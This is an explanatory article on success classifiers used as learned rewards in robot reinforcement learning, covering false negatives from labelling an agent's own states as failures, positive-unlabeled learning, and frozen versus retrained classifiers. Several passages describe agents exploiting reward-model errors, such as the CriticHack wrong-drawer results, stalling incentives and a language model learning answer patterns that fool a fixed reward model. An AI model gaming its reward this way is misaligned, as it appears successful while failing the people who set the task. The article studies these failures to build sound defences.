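# Positive-unlabeled learning for success classifiers trained on an agent's own states

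## How does a success classifier reward an agent, and where do its negative examples come from?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves at a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward), and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In a board game, the rules determine who has won, so they can supply the reward directly. A robot that works from camera images has no such rule for judging success, and writing one usually means building a separate vision system or fitting sensors to the objects in the room.

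A success classifier lets people specify a reward by supplying examples of success instead of writing down what success consists of. It is a model, normally a neural network, that takes in a state of the world, often a camera image, and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the state is to be a success. The agent's reward comes from that number.

A success classifier also needs examples of failure, and many systems get them by labeling the states the agent has visited as failures. Nearly all of these labels are correct while the agent is bad at the task, but many are wrong once it gets good. One way to fix this is positive-unlabeled learning, a set of methods for training a classifier from known positives and unlabeled data.

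### A robot, a book and a shelf

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) gave a robot arm the task of putting a book on a shelf. The arm starts each attempt at a random position, already holding the book, and can put it in any of the shelf's empty slots. The robot's only input is a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels, with no readings from its joints.

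A single photograph of the goal would specify this task badly because it would show the book in one particular slot, and a robot rewarded for matching it would head for that slot wherever it started. A classifier trained on photographs of several good placements can accept all of them. In the experiment, the trained arm usually went for the nearest slot.

A state is the agent's situation at one moment. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, distinguishes the full state from the observation, which is the partial view the agent gets, but Singh and colleagues treat the camera image as the state. For this robot, an action is a small movement of the gripper.

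A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. It usually assigns probabilities to actions instead of fixing a single one, so the same image can lead to slightly different movements. The book robot's policy is a neural network that takes in an image and outputs a movement. Training adjusts the network so that movements that lead to more reward become more likely.

The reward is a number assigned to a state, or to a state and an action together. The agent maximises the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. A policy can therefore pass through many low-reward states, such as the book hanging in mid-air, on the way to a high-reward one.

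After each action, the system saves a transition in the replay buffer: the image before the action, the action itself, and the image after it. The learning algorithm draws random batches from this buffer, so one movement can be used in many updates. This matters on a physical arm, where every movement takes time. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026), a system for teaching industrial assembly robots, uses a buffer that holds up to 200,000 transitions. Until the buffer fills, the clumsy attempts from the first hour stay in it alongside the competent ones from the third.

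### Once around the loop

A person first supplies examples of success. For the bookshelf task, Singh and colleagues supplied 80 images of the book standing properly in a slot. These images show the outcome but not how to reach it. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) presents this as an advantage, because the person doesn't need to know how to bring the outcome about. That paper introduced VICE, the method that the bookshelf experiment extends. According to Singh and colleagues, VICE typically used about 50,000 goal examples when the states were images.

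To update the classifier, the training procedure labels a sample of the success examples "success" and a sample of states from the replay buffer "failure", then adjusts the network to tell the two groups apart. It repeats this update throughout the run. Singh and colleagues mostly settled on ten updates for every 1,000 actions in their simulated tasks.

Methods differ in how they turn the classifier's output into a reward. Singh and colleagues use the logarithm of the success probability, so a state that scores 0.9 gets a reward of about −0.1, and a state that scores 0.01 gets about −4.6. This is useful because the reward often rises smoothly as the agent nears the goal, so the agent can get more for holding a book just in front of the slot than for pointing it at the ceiling. Johannsmeier and Narang instead give a reward of 1 if the score exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise.

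The learning algorithm uses the rewards to update the policy. In the bookshelf system, the buffer stores images and actions but no rewards. The algorithm computes rewards from the current classifier each time it draws a batch, so any change in the classifier changes the reward for old experience as well as new.

Finally, the robot acts with the updated policy, and the new images go into the buffer. The next classifier update samples from these images, again using them as examples of failure. The bookshelf run repeated this loop for 19,000 actions, which took about three hours.

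Later systems kept the same labelling step. The algorithm in *MURAL* (2021) for learning from success examples uses a single set, written with one symbol, as both the replay buffer and the negatives. *SERL* (2024), a software package for reinforcement learning on real robots, offers VICE as one of two ways to train a classifier, and describes VICE as adding every state the policy visits to the training set with a negative label.

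### Why not ask people for the failures?

Of the enormous number of positions a book can be in, only a few count as being on the shelf. The failures include being on the floor, in the gripper, flat on top of the other books, or halfway into a slot at an angle. Fu and colleagues say it is unclear how to sample negatives for such a classifier. Gaps in the negatives matter because the agent searches for high scores, and a state unlike anything in the training set may get one by accident. Singh and colleagues argue that a hand-made set of failures prevents this exploitation of the classifier only if it covers the whole state space.

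Labelling every state the robot sees would solve the problem, but a typical run collects tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A person who labelled them all would be supplying the reward by hand, which the classifier is meant to avoid.

Existing data also supplies few labelled failures. *RoboReward* (2026) notes that successful demonstrations dominate most open robot datasets, so it creates failures from the successes. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) reports that diverse labelled failures are expensive to collect and that logs of past robot behaviour rarely have clean success and failure labels. In its real-robot experiments, a large off-the-shelf vision-language model judges success.

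But some of the strongest results in robot learning come from systems that use hand-labeled failures. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, typically collect 200 positives and 1,000 negatives per task by steering the robot remotely, which takes around five minutes. They add more examples where the classifier makes mistakes, and it is generally more than 95% accurate on evaluation data. Johannsmeier and Narang use the same approach with about 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives per task. Their operator holds down a button while the task is complete, and every other frame counts as a failure. They deliberately include near misses, such as a memory module that is only partly in its socket, and they freeze the classifier before the robot starts to learn.

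For a narrow insertion task with fixed cameras, an operator can collect failure examples easily enough. Classifiers trained on these examples also avoid the labelling problem described below, because they never train on the agent's own states. The case for using visited states is stronger when failures are varied and hard to foresee, or when the classifier has to keep up with an agent that reaches states its operator did not anticipate.

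Using visited states as negatives requires no extra data collection, since they are already in the replay buffer. They also come from the regions the agent explores, which no operator can list in advance. Early in training, the label "failure" is almost always correct. *SUN* (2026), a paper on exploration, observes that an agent rarely reaches its goal at this stage, so its replay buffer contains almost only negatives. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) reports an early success rate of 2–5% for its policy, low enough that the training method keeps a second buffer for successful attempts to prevent failed ones from dominating the updates.

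### From five wrong labels to four hundred

Those percentages count attempts. The share of successful states is smaller still, because even in a successful attempt the agent spends most of its time reaching the goal. To take invented but moderate numbers, suppose that 5% of the book robot's early attempts succeed, and that in a successful attempt the book is on the shelf for the last tenth of the images. Then 5 in every 1,000 visited states are successes. If nearly every attempt succeeds late in training, and the robot is quick enough that the book is on the shelf for the last 40% of the images, the share rises to about 400 in every 1,000.

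| Sample of 1,000 visited states | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Book on the shelf | 5 | 400 |
| Book not on the shelf | 995 | 600 |
| States with the label "failure" | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong labels | 5 | 400 |

The third row shows the flaw in the labelling rule. The rule ignores what is in each image, so it labels 1,000 images as failures whether the robot never succeeds or almost always does.

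Counting the 80 success examples, the training data early on contains 85 images of a book on a shelf, 5 of them mislabeled. Late in training there are 480 such images, and 400 of them, or five in six, are mislabeled. This ratio is not an error rate for the finished model, because the effect of the wrong labels depends on how often the training procedure draws from each group. But all the wrong labels fall on states the robot is supposed to reach, and their number grows as the robot improves.

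A false negative can be either a visited success state that was labelled "failure" or a success that the trained classifier scores as a failure. Either error can occur without the other, since a classifier may score a state correctly despite some bad labels, or wrongly even when every label was right. The table counts successes mislabelled as failures.

The class prior is the true share of successes among the visited states used to train the classifier. In the example, it is 0.005 early and 0.4 late. It is unknown during a run because measuring it would require the missing labels. It also changes as the policy improves, though not necessarily in step with the policy. A buffer full of old failures can have a low class prior even when the robot now succeeds every time.

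Asking a person to label a few states during training doesn't fully prevent successes from being used as negative examples. In Singh and colleagues' bookshelf run, the system queried the user about every 250 actions, showing the state with the highest success score since the last query and asking whether it was a success. The user answered 75 queries, covering 0.4% of the states. Confirmed successes were added to the 80 original examples, but the published algorithm has no step that removes them from the replay buffer, so the same image could later appear in training as both a positive and a negative.

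### Treating visited states as a mixture

Positive-negative (PN) training counts every visited state as a failure. Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning uses the same images but makes a weaker assumption. It still treats the success examples as known positives, but it treats the visited states as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures. PN training treats the late sample in the table as 1,000 failures, while PU learning with the right class prior treats it as 400 successes and 600 failures, without knowing which states are which.

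*Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025), which uses PU learning to select training data for agents that pursue many goals, describes treating all unlabelled data as negative as a source of systematic bias, because it penalises the positives hidden in that data. This is also the standard view in the wider literature on classification. The class prior, which is the proportion of positives in the unlabelled data, matters so much to the method because knowing it makes it possible to correct the bias without knowing any individual label.

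Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, applied positive-unlabeled learning to learned rewards. They argue that one can reasonably treat an agent's states as negatives while its policy is more or less random. As the policy improves, it begins to complete the task, and some of its states become positives. No ground truth is available to separate these from the negatives, so all of the agent's states should be treated as unlabelled.

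They made the argument chiefly about adversarial imitation, which runs the same loop with demonstrations in place of success examples. The best-known version is GAIL, introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016). An expert supplies recordings of the whole task. A classifier, called a discriminator, trains to separate the expert's states and actions from the agent's, and the agent trains to earn a high "expert" score, with the two kinds of update alternating. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) describes the usual cycle as acting and storing the experience in a replay buffer, updating the discriminator, and updating the policy. GAIL's labels are never false as records of whether data came from the expert or the agent, however skilful the agent becomes. They can be wrong only if the aim is to complete the task and "expert" is taken to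 mean success and "agent" failure. Xu and Denil adopt that reading, arguing that in most uses of imitation learning people care more about getting the task done than about copying the expert exactly.

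## Should the classifier be fixed or retrained as the agent learns?

Successes mislabeled as failures enter the training data only when the classifier is retrained on the agent's states. A fixed classifier is trained before the agent starts and never uses those states, so the agent's progress can't add mislabeled successes to its training data. It can still score a success too low, for instance because the light in the room has changed.

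The main weakness of a fixed classifier is that the agent can learn to exploit its errors. Suppose the book robot finds that holding the book at a certain angle in front of an empty slot makes the camera image look enough like a shelved book to score 0.95. With the logarithmic reward, that state earns about −0.05, close to the maximum of 0, so the robot gains little by letting go of the book. Practice makes this worse, because the learning algorithm moves the policy towards high scores whether or not they are correct. A classifier's accuracy on images collected by an operator is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the images a trained agent will produce.

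Retraining on visited states closes such loopholes automatically. As the robot keeps holding the book at the lucky angle, those images fill the replay buffer, the next updates label them "failure", and their score drops until the robot tries something else. But the updates also label the robot's images of a properly shelved book "failure", which lowers their scores too. The success examples partly offset this drop because they resemble those images, but the offset weakens as successes take up more of the buffer.

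### The early case for retraining

Fu and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulation in 2018. Their fixed classifier learned to separate success examples from an equal number of states visited by a random policy. VICE kept retraining its classifier on states from the current policy. The agents had to steer a point through a small maze, crawl to a spot 3 metres away as a four-legged "ant", or push a cylinder to a target with a robot arm. Each task had an "ALL" objective, to be in a success state at every step, and an "ANY" objective, to reach one at least once.

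The table gives the final distance to the goal over five trials, with standard deviations in brackets. The agent in the last column received a reward of 1 inside the true goal region and 0 elsewhere.

| Task and objective | VICE | Fixed classifier | True goal region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, ALL | 0.20 (0.19) | 0.35 (0.29) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Maze, ANY | 0.23 (0.15) | 0.37 (0.21) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Ant, ALL | 0.64 (0.32) | 2.71 (0.75) | 1.61 (1.35) |
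| Ant, ANY | 0.62 (0.55) | 3.93 (1.56) | 1.01 (1.55) |
| Pusher, ALL | 0.09 (0.01) | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |
| Pusher, ANY | 0.11 (0.01) | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |

The maze results differ by less than their spread, but the ant results differ sharply. The ant started 3 metres from the goal. With the fixed classifier, it made almost no progress under ALL and finished farther from the goal than it started under ANY. With VICE, it got close to the goal despite any false negatives the classifier produced.

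This is still a weak test of fixed classifiers in general. A random policy probably keeps the ant near its starting point, so the fixed classifier was trained on few or no examples of failures elsewhere. VICE's classifier also has a different mathematical form that includes the policy's action probabilities, so the two methods differ in more than whether the classifier is retrained.

VICE also beat the true goal-region reward on the ant and pusher tasks. Fu and colleagues attribute this to shaping, meaning that the learned reward rises as the agent approaches the goal and so guides it before it first succeeds. Greater accuracy can't explain the result, because the goal-region reward already identifies success correctly. Shaping may also explain some of VICE's lead over the fixed classifier.

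### Asking a person about the highest scores

A year later, Singh and colleagues tested two remedies for exploitation on a real robot, separately and together. One was to treat visited states as failures, as VICE does. The other, which they named RAQ (reinforcement learning with active queries), was to ask a person about a few states during training. VICE-RAQ combines the two, and the "naive" classifier uses neither. Each task had 80 success examples. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

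| Task | Queries per run | Naive classifier | RAQ | VICE | VICE-RAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The naive classifier failed every time, and neither remedy was reliable alone. With only ten trials, however, individual results could easily have come out differently. VICE never succeeded at pushing the real mug, but it solved a simulated version of the task with all five random seeds, starting from only 10 success examples. The results for simulated door opening fit the overall pattern better, with VICE-RAQ succeeding nearly 100% of the time while VICE and RAQ each failed on some seeds.

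Singh and colleagues' system asked about the highest-scoring state because the common approach of asking about the examples the model is least sure of didn't work very well. They cared more about removing false positives than about accuracy everywhere, and only a state that the classifier scores as a success can be a false positive. Those are also the states the agent is trying to reach. Failures are easy to find in most tasks, so asking about an uncertain state would often just yield another failure.

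RAQ adds both "yes" and "no" answers to the training data, and a "no" corrects a false positive that the agent could otherwise exploit. VICE-RAQ adds each "yes" as a new positive but ignores a "no", because the state is already in the replay buffer as a failure. So once visited states serve as negatives, the queries supply examples of the agent's own successes, which offset some of the false negatives, rather than correcting false positives. Singh and colleagues present the queries mainly as a way to manage with fewer initial examples. Either effect could explain the jump from 0% to 100% on the mug task, since 80 images may have been too few for VICE.

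When the user confirms an image as a success, a copy stays in the replay buffer as a negative, but this does little harm. By the end of the bookshelf run there were at most 155 positives and about 19,000 visited states. If each update draws equally from the two groups, a confirmed image is drawn as a success more than 100 times as often as it is drawn as a failure. Successes the user was never asked about are a bigger problem. If 4,000 of the 19,000 images showed a book on the shelf, the user confirmed at most 75 of them, and the other 3,925 or more appeared in training only as failures.

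### Freezing a classifier after training on near misses

Unlike VICE, some of the most successful recent robot systems freeze the classifier. HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues' system that uses hand-labelled failures, reached a 100% success rate on every task in its results table, including inserting a memory module and flipping an object in a pan. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Johannsmeier and Narang built PAKT on the same approach in 2026, and it succeeded in 98–100% of 100 test attempts on each of four assembly tasks.

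Both systems rely on failures collected before training. PAKT's negatives include partly inserted parts, unevenly seated parts and a memory module touching the wrong slot. Johannsmeier and Narang credit these hard negatives with reducing false positives during training. The all-or-nothing reward also helps because the robot gains nothing by raising a bad state's score from 0.2 to 0.6. However, such a reward doesn't guide the robot towards the goal, so both systems also use human demonstrations and corrections.

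These tasks also suit a frozen classifier. In PAKT the robot starts each attempt already holding the part, within 2 centimetres of a standard position in each horizontal direction, and the cameras are fixed to its wrist, so the classifier only has to judge a fairly small range of images. A person watches the training and takes over when the robot goes wrong, so someone would probably notice early if the robot had learned to fool the classifier. Neither set of results includes a retrained classifier for comparison, so they show that freezing can be good enough here, but not how retraining would compare.

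Other systems keep HIL-SERL's training method but replace its classifier. In *SLOPE* (2026), a human operator judges success during the run, which avoids both kinds of error but requires the operator's constant attention. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) gets its success reward from a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. Its success rates rose steadily on three real-robot tasks. The same setup with RoboReward, a general-purpose pretrained reward model, did not improve reliably because RoboReward was poor at distinguishing near-successes from real ones. Evidently, even a broadly pretrained reward model still needs examples of near misses.

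### Frozen models that pass the usual checks

*Robometer* (2026), which introduces another pretrained reward model, describes a policy exploiting RoboReward's errors. In cluttered scenes, RoboReward often gave 5 out of 5 when the robot was handling the wrong object. A policy trained on those scores often dropped the corn into the dish rack instead of the pot.

Robometer has a similar fault. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026; not the HIL-SERL team) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of three. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. Training with a frozen Robometer as the reward raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the reward came from the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

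The effect also appeared on a physical robot. The Robometer-trained policies opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of attempts, compared with 10.0% for the policies trained on true completion and 8.3% for the starting policy.

A developer following normal practice would have missed this, because the success rate went up and the reward model looked accurate. Given a random success and a random failure from the starting policy, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. But most failures were easy to spot because the robot had hardly done anything. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. In a related set of drawer attempts, Robometer's own test for success accepted 89% of the wrong-drawer failures and only 73% of the real successes.

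*CriticHack* explains the double rise with a standard result about training that penalises a policy for straying from where it started. The best policy under such a penalty makes each kind of attempt more or less common according to its score:

new share = old share × exp(score/β) ÷ (average of exp(score/β) over all attempts)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.5, opening either drawer scores 0.7, and everything else scores 0.2. From the starting shares above, successes then rise from 17% to 30% of attempts, wrong-drawer failures rise from 14% to 25%, and the remaining failures shrink from 69% to 45%. A failure can spread without outscoring success, as long as it outscores the attempts it replaces.

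The starting policy was already opening the wrong drawer, and training made that mistake more common. This differs from a common description of exploitation, in which the agent wanders into strange states, and it makes the problem partly predictable. Before training, a developer can score the starting policy's attempts and look for any type of failure that scores above the attempts it competes with. *CriticHack* reports that this check gave the right prediction in all nine studies where its team applied it. The check can't reveal a failure that the starting policy never produces, so it is less useful for an agent that learns from scratch.

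The same team also repaired the reward without retraining the model. They scored each attempt again on re-rendered images in which every object not named in the instruction was back in its original place. Opening the upper drawer then earned nothing extra. Successes rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, close to the results with the true reward. The repair needs no labels, but it needs a way to re-render the scene.

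### Frozen and updated classifiers compared

*EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared a frozen success classifier with an updated one on a real robot arm. The arm learned to push a piece of candy and to stow a medicine box, and the scene changed twice during each run. A person confirmed successes as they happened, and the updated classifier trained on the confirmed images as positives and all other images as provisional negatives.

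By the end of training, the updated classifier agreed with the person's confirmations about 96% of the time on the candy task, and the frozen one about 46%. On the medicine box task, the figures were about 91% and 40%. The measure gives equal weight to confirmed and unconfirmed images, so guessing would score 50%, and the frozen classifier did worse than that on both tasks. But the measure is biased towards the updated classifier, because it trained on the same kind of label. If the person forgot to confirm a success, a classifier that recognised it would be marked wrong.

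Task success, a fairer measure, was also higher with classifier updates. Under changed lighting, the full system succeeded in 93% of candy attempts and 73% of box attempts, compared with 70% and 47% for a version without the updates. Each figure comes from one trained policy and 30 to 60 attempts, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues surround the updates with safeguards:

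- A new version must exceed 92% balanced accuracy on held-out images before the system accepts it.
- The working classifier then moves only a tenth of the way towards the new version.
- A penalty discourages it from drifting far from the original.
- The classifier's own predictions never become positive labels, so it can't talk itself into a false success.

Under the last rule, if the classifier detects a success before the person confirms it, the attempt ends with a reward but no confirmation, and the image enters the training data as a negative. A classifier that gets quicker at recognising success could therefore add more mislabelled successes to the data for its next update. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the negatives include such successes. They accept a classifier that scores too low because a false positive does more damage, ending the attempt early and teaching the robot that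 it has succeeded.

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to solve mathematics problems using a learned reward. They warn that a model trained against a fixed reward model can learn answer patterns that score well whether or not the answers are correct. Continually updating the reward model gave better results on several mathematics benchmarks than keeping it fixed. The one gain they single out is small, at 0.54% in average accuracy for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

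The updates in *Cooper* use answers accepted by a rule-based checker as positives, and don't treat the language model's other answers as failures by default. In a test, 96% of the answers the checker accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct answers. Using its rejections as negatives would have mislabelled more than a third of the correct answers. Hong and colleagues instead had a second language model turn correct solutions into wrong ones, and ran the checker on the results. This gives the benefit of updating with few false negatives, but it relies on reference answers, and a robot looking at a bookshelf has no equivalent.

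### When to choose each

A frozen classifier is the better choice when an operator can produce most of the plausible failures in advance and the cameras, lighting and objects will stay the same. Precise insertion tasks often meet both conditions. It makes sense to test the classifier first on attempts by the starting policy and measure accuracy for each type of failure, since overall accuracy can hide poor performance on an important one. If the training data may not cover enough states, positive-unlabeled learning can also be used to restrict a fixed reward model to the states the data supports, as Xu and Denil found.

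Retraining is worth the effort when the scene will change or when the agent is likely to fail in ways its operator can't foresee, which may happen when it learns from scratch over a wide range of states. People or a reliable checker can correctly label some of the new data. If neither can label much of it, many visited states remain unlabeled. These include both successes and failures, and labeling them all as failures does more harm as the agent improves.

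Successes are rare early in training, so retraining on visited states introduces almost no false negatives then. The agent also makes its most varied mistakes during this period. A team could retrain early and freeze the classifier once successes become common, but they need an estimate of the class prior to know when that happens.

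## What does the classifier learn when the agent's successes are labelled as failures?

The success examples raise the classifier's score for a shelved book, and the visited states mislabelled as failures lower it. The score settles where the two effects balance.

Suppose half of each batch comes from the success examples and half from the visited states. Let p₊(s) be the density of the success examples at state s, or roughly the share of them that look like s, and let p_π(s) be the same for the visited states. Classifiers usually train on a loss of −log D(s) for a state with the label "success" and −log(1 − D(s)) for a state with the label "failure". Over many batches, the loss at state s is proportional to

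−p₊(s) log D(s) − p_π(s) log(1 − D(s))

Setting the derivative to zero gives the score with the smallest loss:

D(s) = p₊(s) ÷ (p₊(s) + p_π(s))

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proved this result for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another, the discriminator, is trained to tell them from real ones. The proof assumes unlimited data and a classifier flexible enough to set every state's score separately. A real network only approximates this, but the formula shows which scores training on these labels pushes it towards.

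### When the agent's successes look like the examples

In the simplest case, the agent's successes have the same distribution as the success examples, and no failure looks like a success. If a fraction η of the visited states are successes, then p_π(s) = η p₊(s) for every successful state s. The formula becomes D = 1/(1 + η) for a success and D = 0 for a failure.

For the late bookshelf sample, where η was 0.4, a shelved book scores 0.71. The drop is relatively mild because the batches are balanced. If the training procedure drew from the 80 examples and 1,000 visited states in proportion to their numbers, the score would be 0.17, because five in six images of a shelved book have the label "failure".

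The effect on the agent depends on how the system turns D into a reward. There are three common forms:

- **log D**, which Singh and colleagues used for the bookshelf.
- **−log(1 − D)**, which Xu and Denil use in their version of GAIL.
- **log D − log(1 − D)**, the sum of the other two, called the log-odds. VICE uses this form.

The table gives each reward for a success under the ideal classifier, using natural logarithms. The last row gives the rewards for a failure that the agent visits.

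| Share of successes, η | D | log D | −log(1 − D) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | −0.10 | 2.40 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | −0.41 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Any failure | 0 | −∞ | 0 | −∞ |

The reward for success shrinks in every column but always stays above the reward for failure, so false negatives alone don't make this ideal classifier rank failures above successes. At η = 1 the agent visits no failures, and the formula doesn't determine the score of a state that appears in neither group. A replay buffer that still holds old failures avoids this problem.

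The reward gap between success and failure shrinks by a different amount under each of the three forms. If the system keeps D between 0.01 and 0.99 so that no reward is infinite, then as η rises from near 0 to 1, the gap falls by about 15% with log D, by half with the log-odds and by about 85% with −log(1 − D). On this measure, log D is the safest choice.

But log D is never positive, which causes another problem. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, explain that negative rewards encourage the agent to end an attempt early, while the positive rewards from −log(1 − D) encourage it to keep going. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compared the reward forms on small arcade games where an attempt can end early. Both log D and the log-odds performed poorly, which they attribute to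 mostly negative rewards.

With −log(1 − D), a smaller reward for success can let the robot earn more by stalling than by finishing. Suppose an attempt ends as soon as the book is on the shelf, and a real network gives a score of 0.1 to a book held just in front of the slot. Holding it there earns 0.105 per step. When η is 0.01, finishing earns 4.6, so the robot would have to stall for 44 steps to earn more. When η is 0.4, finishing earns only 1.25, so 12 steps are enough. Further retraining would lower the score for stalling as those images filled the buffer, but until then the robot would have a reason to stall.

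A cut-off can remove the reward altogether. PAKT's cut-off of 0.85 avoids this because its classifier is frozen. With the ideal retrained classifier, the same cut-off would remove the reward for success once η passed 0.18.

### Two slots on the shelf

The calculation so far assumed that the robot's successes match the examples. Suppose instead that the shelf has two free slots, A and B, and the person photographed a book in each equally often. The robot has found A easier to reach, so 80% of its visited states show a book in A, 20% are failures, and none show a book in B.

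| State | Share of success examples | Share of visited states | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book in A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 ÷ 1.3 = 0.38 |
| Book in B | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Book not on the shelf | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Both slots are equally good, but the classifier gives A a score of 0.38 and B a score of 1. If only scores above 0.5 earn a reward of 1, the robot gets no reward for putting the book in A, just as it gets none for dropping it on the floor. The robot has mastered the task but now gets zero reward in every state it visits.

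A still gets a higher reward than failure under the other reward formulas, but its log-odds reward is −0.47, so every extra step with the book in place lowers the robot's total. Under −log(1 − D), the reward for A is 0.49, less than half of the 1.25 in the stalling example.

A state scores below 0.5 whenever it makes up a larger share of the visited states than of the examples. Varied examples make this happen sooner because each outcome makes up a smaller share of them. If the examples show three slots equally often, each slot accounts for a third of them. If a robot always uses the nearest slot, and the book is there in 40% of its images, a perfect placement scores 0.45. Yet a main reason to use a classifier instead of a single goal image was to show that several outcomes are acceptable.

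### When the lighting gives the answer away

A success example can differ from a visited state in ways that have nothing to do with success. If the person photographed the shelf in the morning and the robot practises in the afternoon, the light alone separates the two groups. No visited state then looks quite like an example, so the formula gives 1 for every example and 0 for every visited state, including the successes. More data wouldn't help, because the difference is real. Xu and Denil name lighting as an artefact that discriminators can use this way, which keeps the reward low whatever the agent does.

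As the robot improves, the classifier gains more from using the light. Suppose again that the robot's successes match the examples, and consider a classifier whose only input is whether the book is on the shelf. Early in training, when η is 0, its lowest possible average loss on a balanced batch is 0 because the book's position separates the groups perfectly. This minimum rises to 0.17 at η = 0.1, 0.48 at η = 0.5 and 0.69 at η = 1, when the robot always succeeds and the book's position no longer helps. A classifier that also uses the light can reach a loss of 0 in each case.

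With few examples, the classifier doesn't even need a consistent difference between them and the agent's states, because it can memorise the examples. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) reports this in simulated robot tasks with 100 human demonstrations each. In a task where the arm had to lift a red block, a version of GAIL with modified training earned a reward of about 165 out of a possible 200. Adding two irrelevant blocks, one blue and one green, reduced its reward to about 30.

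The discriminator had memorised where the blocks started in all 100 demonstrations. Its scores for those demonstrations approached 1, while 25 new demonstrations of the same task scored below 0.5. When the agent's attempts started from block positions taken from the demonstrations, the discriminator could no longer use those positions to distinguish attempts from demonstrations, and the agent did much better.

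These results don't isolate the effect of false negatives. That version of GAIL already ended attempts early when the discriminator's score stayed high, which kept many successes out of the negatives, and the discriminator still memorised the positions. False negatives make such shortcuts more useful to a classifier, but small datasets and visible differences between the sources can also lead a classifier to learn them.

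Ordinary remedies for overfitting have limits here. Żołna, Reed and colleagues randomly varied the images' brightness, contrast and cropping in all of their main comparisons, but the extra blocks still caused the GAIL agent to fail. A discriminator needs information about where blocks are to reward lifting one, so restricting what it can learn in general may also hide that information.

### Is a score of 0.5 the intended result?

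Many researchers in adversarial imitation would disagree that these labels are wrong. In their view, the discriminator is meant to estimate how often the expert reaches a state compared with the agent. The log-odds in the formula are the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities, log(p₊(s)/p_π(s)). Chirra and colleagues and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) both describe the discriminator's output this way.

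A falling score is then useful. In the two-slot example, the score for A is low because the robot uses A more than the examples do, and the high score for B draws the robot towards B. As the robot shifts, the scores move closer together. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the ideal GAN reaches its optimum only when the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones. At that point the discriminator D outputs 0.5 everywhere, and the generator has nothing left to learn.

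VICE applies the same aim to success examples. Fu and colleagues describe its objective as imitation, with a model whose samples match the data.

A person who cares only about success also has a reason to want this match. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) points out that success examples don't show how reliably a state solves the task. Fifty photographs of slot A could come from 50 attempts at using it or from 5,000. If the agent prepares for the worst case, its best policy makes its distribution of states as close as possible to that of the examples, as measured by the squared Hellinger distance.

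If a robot has the book on the shelf in 40% of its images, splitting its successes evenly between A and B gives twice the worst-case value of always using A. A robot that splits them would also still succeed half the time if the photographs of A turned out to be mistakes.

This is a good argument for matching when the examples may be unreliable. It is weaker as a general defence of PN training on success examples, partly because the agent usually can't match them. The examples all show a book on a shelf, but the robot has to carry the book there, and images of it doing so also count as visited states. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that an exact match would require the agent to spend every step in a success state, which is impossible in most practical environments. An agent can in principle match full demonstrations, because the expert also has to carry the book.

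This impossibility keeps the reward from going flat. If the robot spends 40% of its time with the book on the shelf, split evenly between the slots, the ideal classifier gives each slot 0.5 ÷ 0.7 = 0.71 and gives failures 0. But the guarantee about 0.5 everywhere then doesn't describe what the robot is approaching, and it can't be used to justify the lower scores along the way.

Matching may also be the wrong goal, because the person who photographed both slots equally often probably meant that either would do. Eysenbach and colleagues describe a person who usually puts things away at eye level and a robot that mostly works with the shelves near the floor. Comparing the two distributions would make the high shelves look more satisfactory, though they may be much harder for the robot to reach.

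This pressure can change what an agent does, as shown in a small navigation experiment with two groups of success states, one closer than the other. When the negatives were a fixed, uniform set of visited states, the agent went straight to the closer group. When states from the current policy were continually added to the negatives, the final agent visited both groups. The classifier predicts future success instead of judging the current state, but the paper's explanation matches the one for the two-slot example. States that the policy visits often become common among the negatives, so their scores fall. Visiting both groups is sensible if some of the success examples may be wrong, but it wastes effort if reaching either group is enough.

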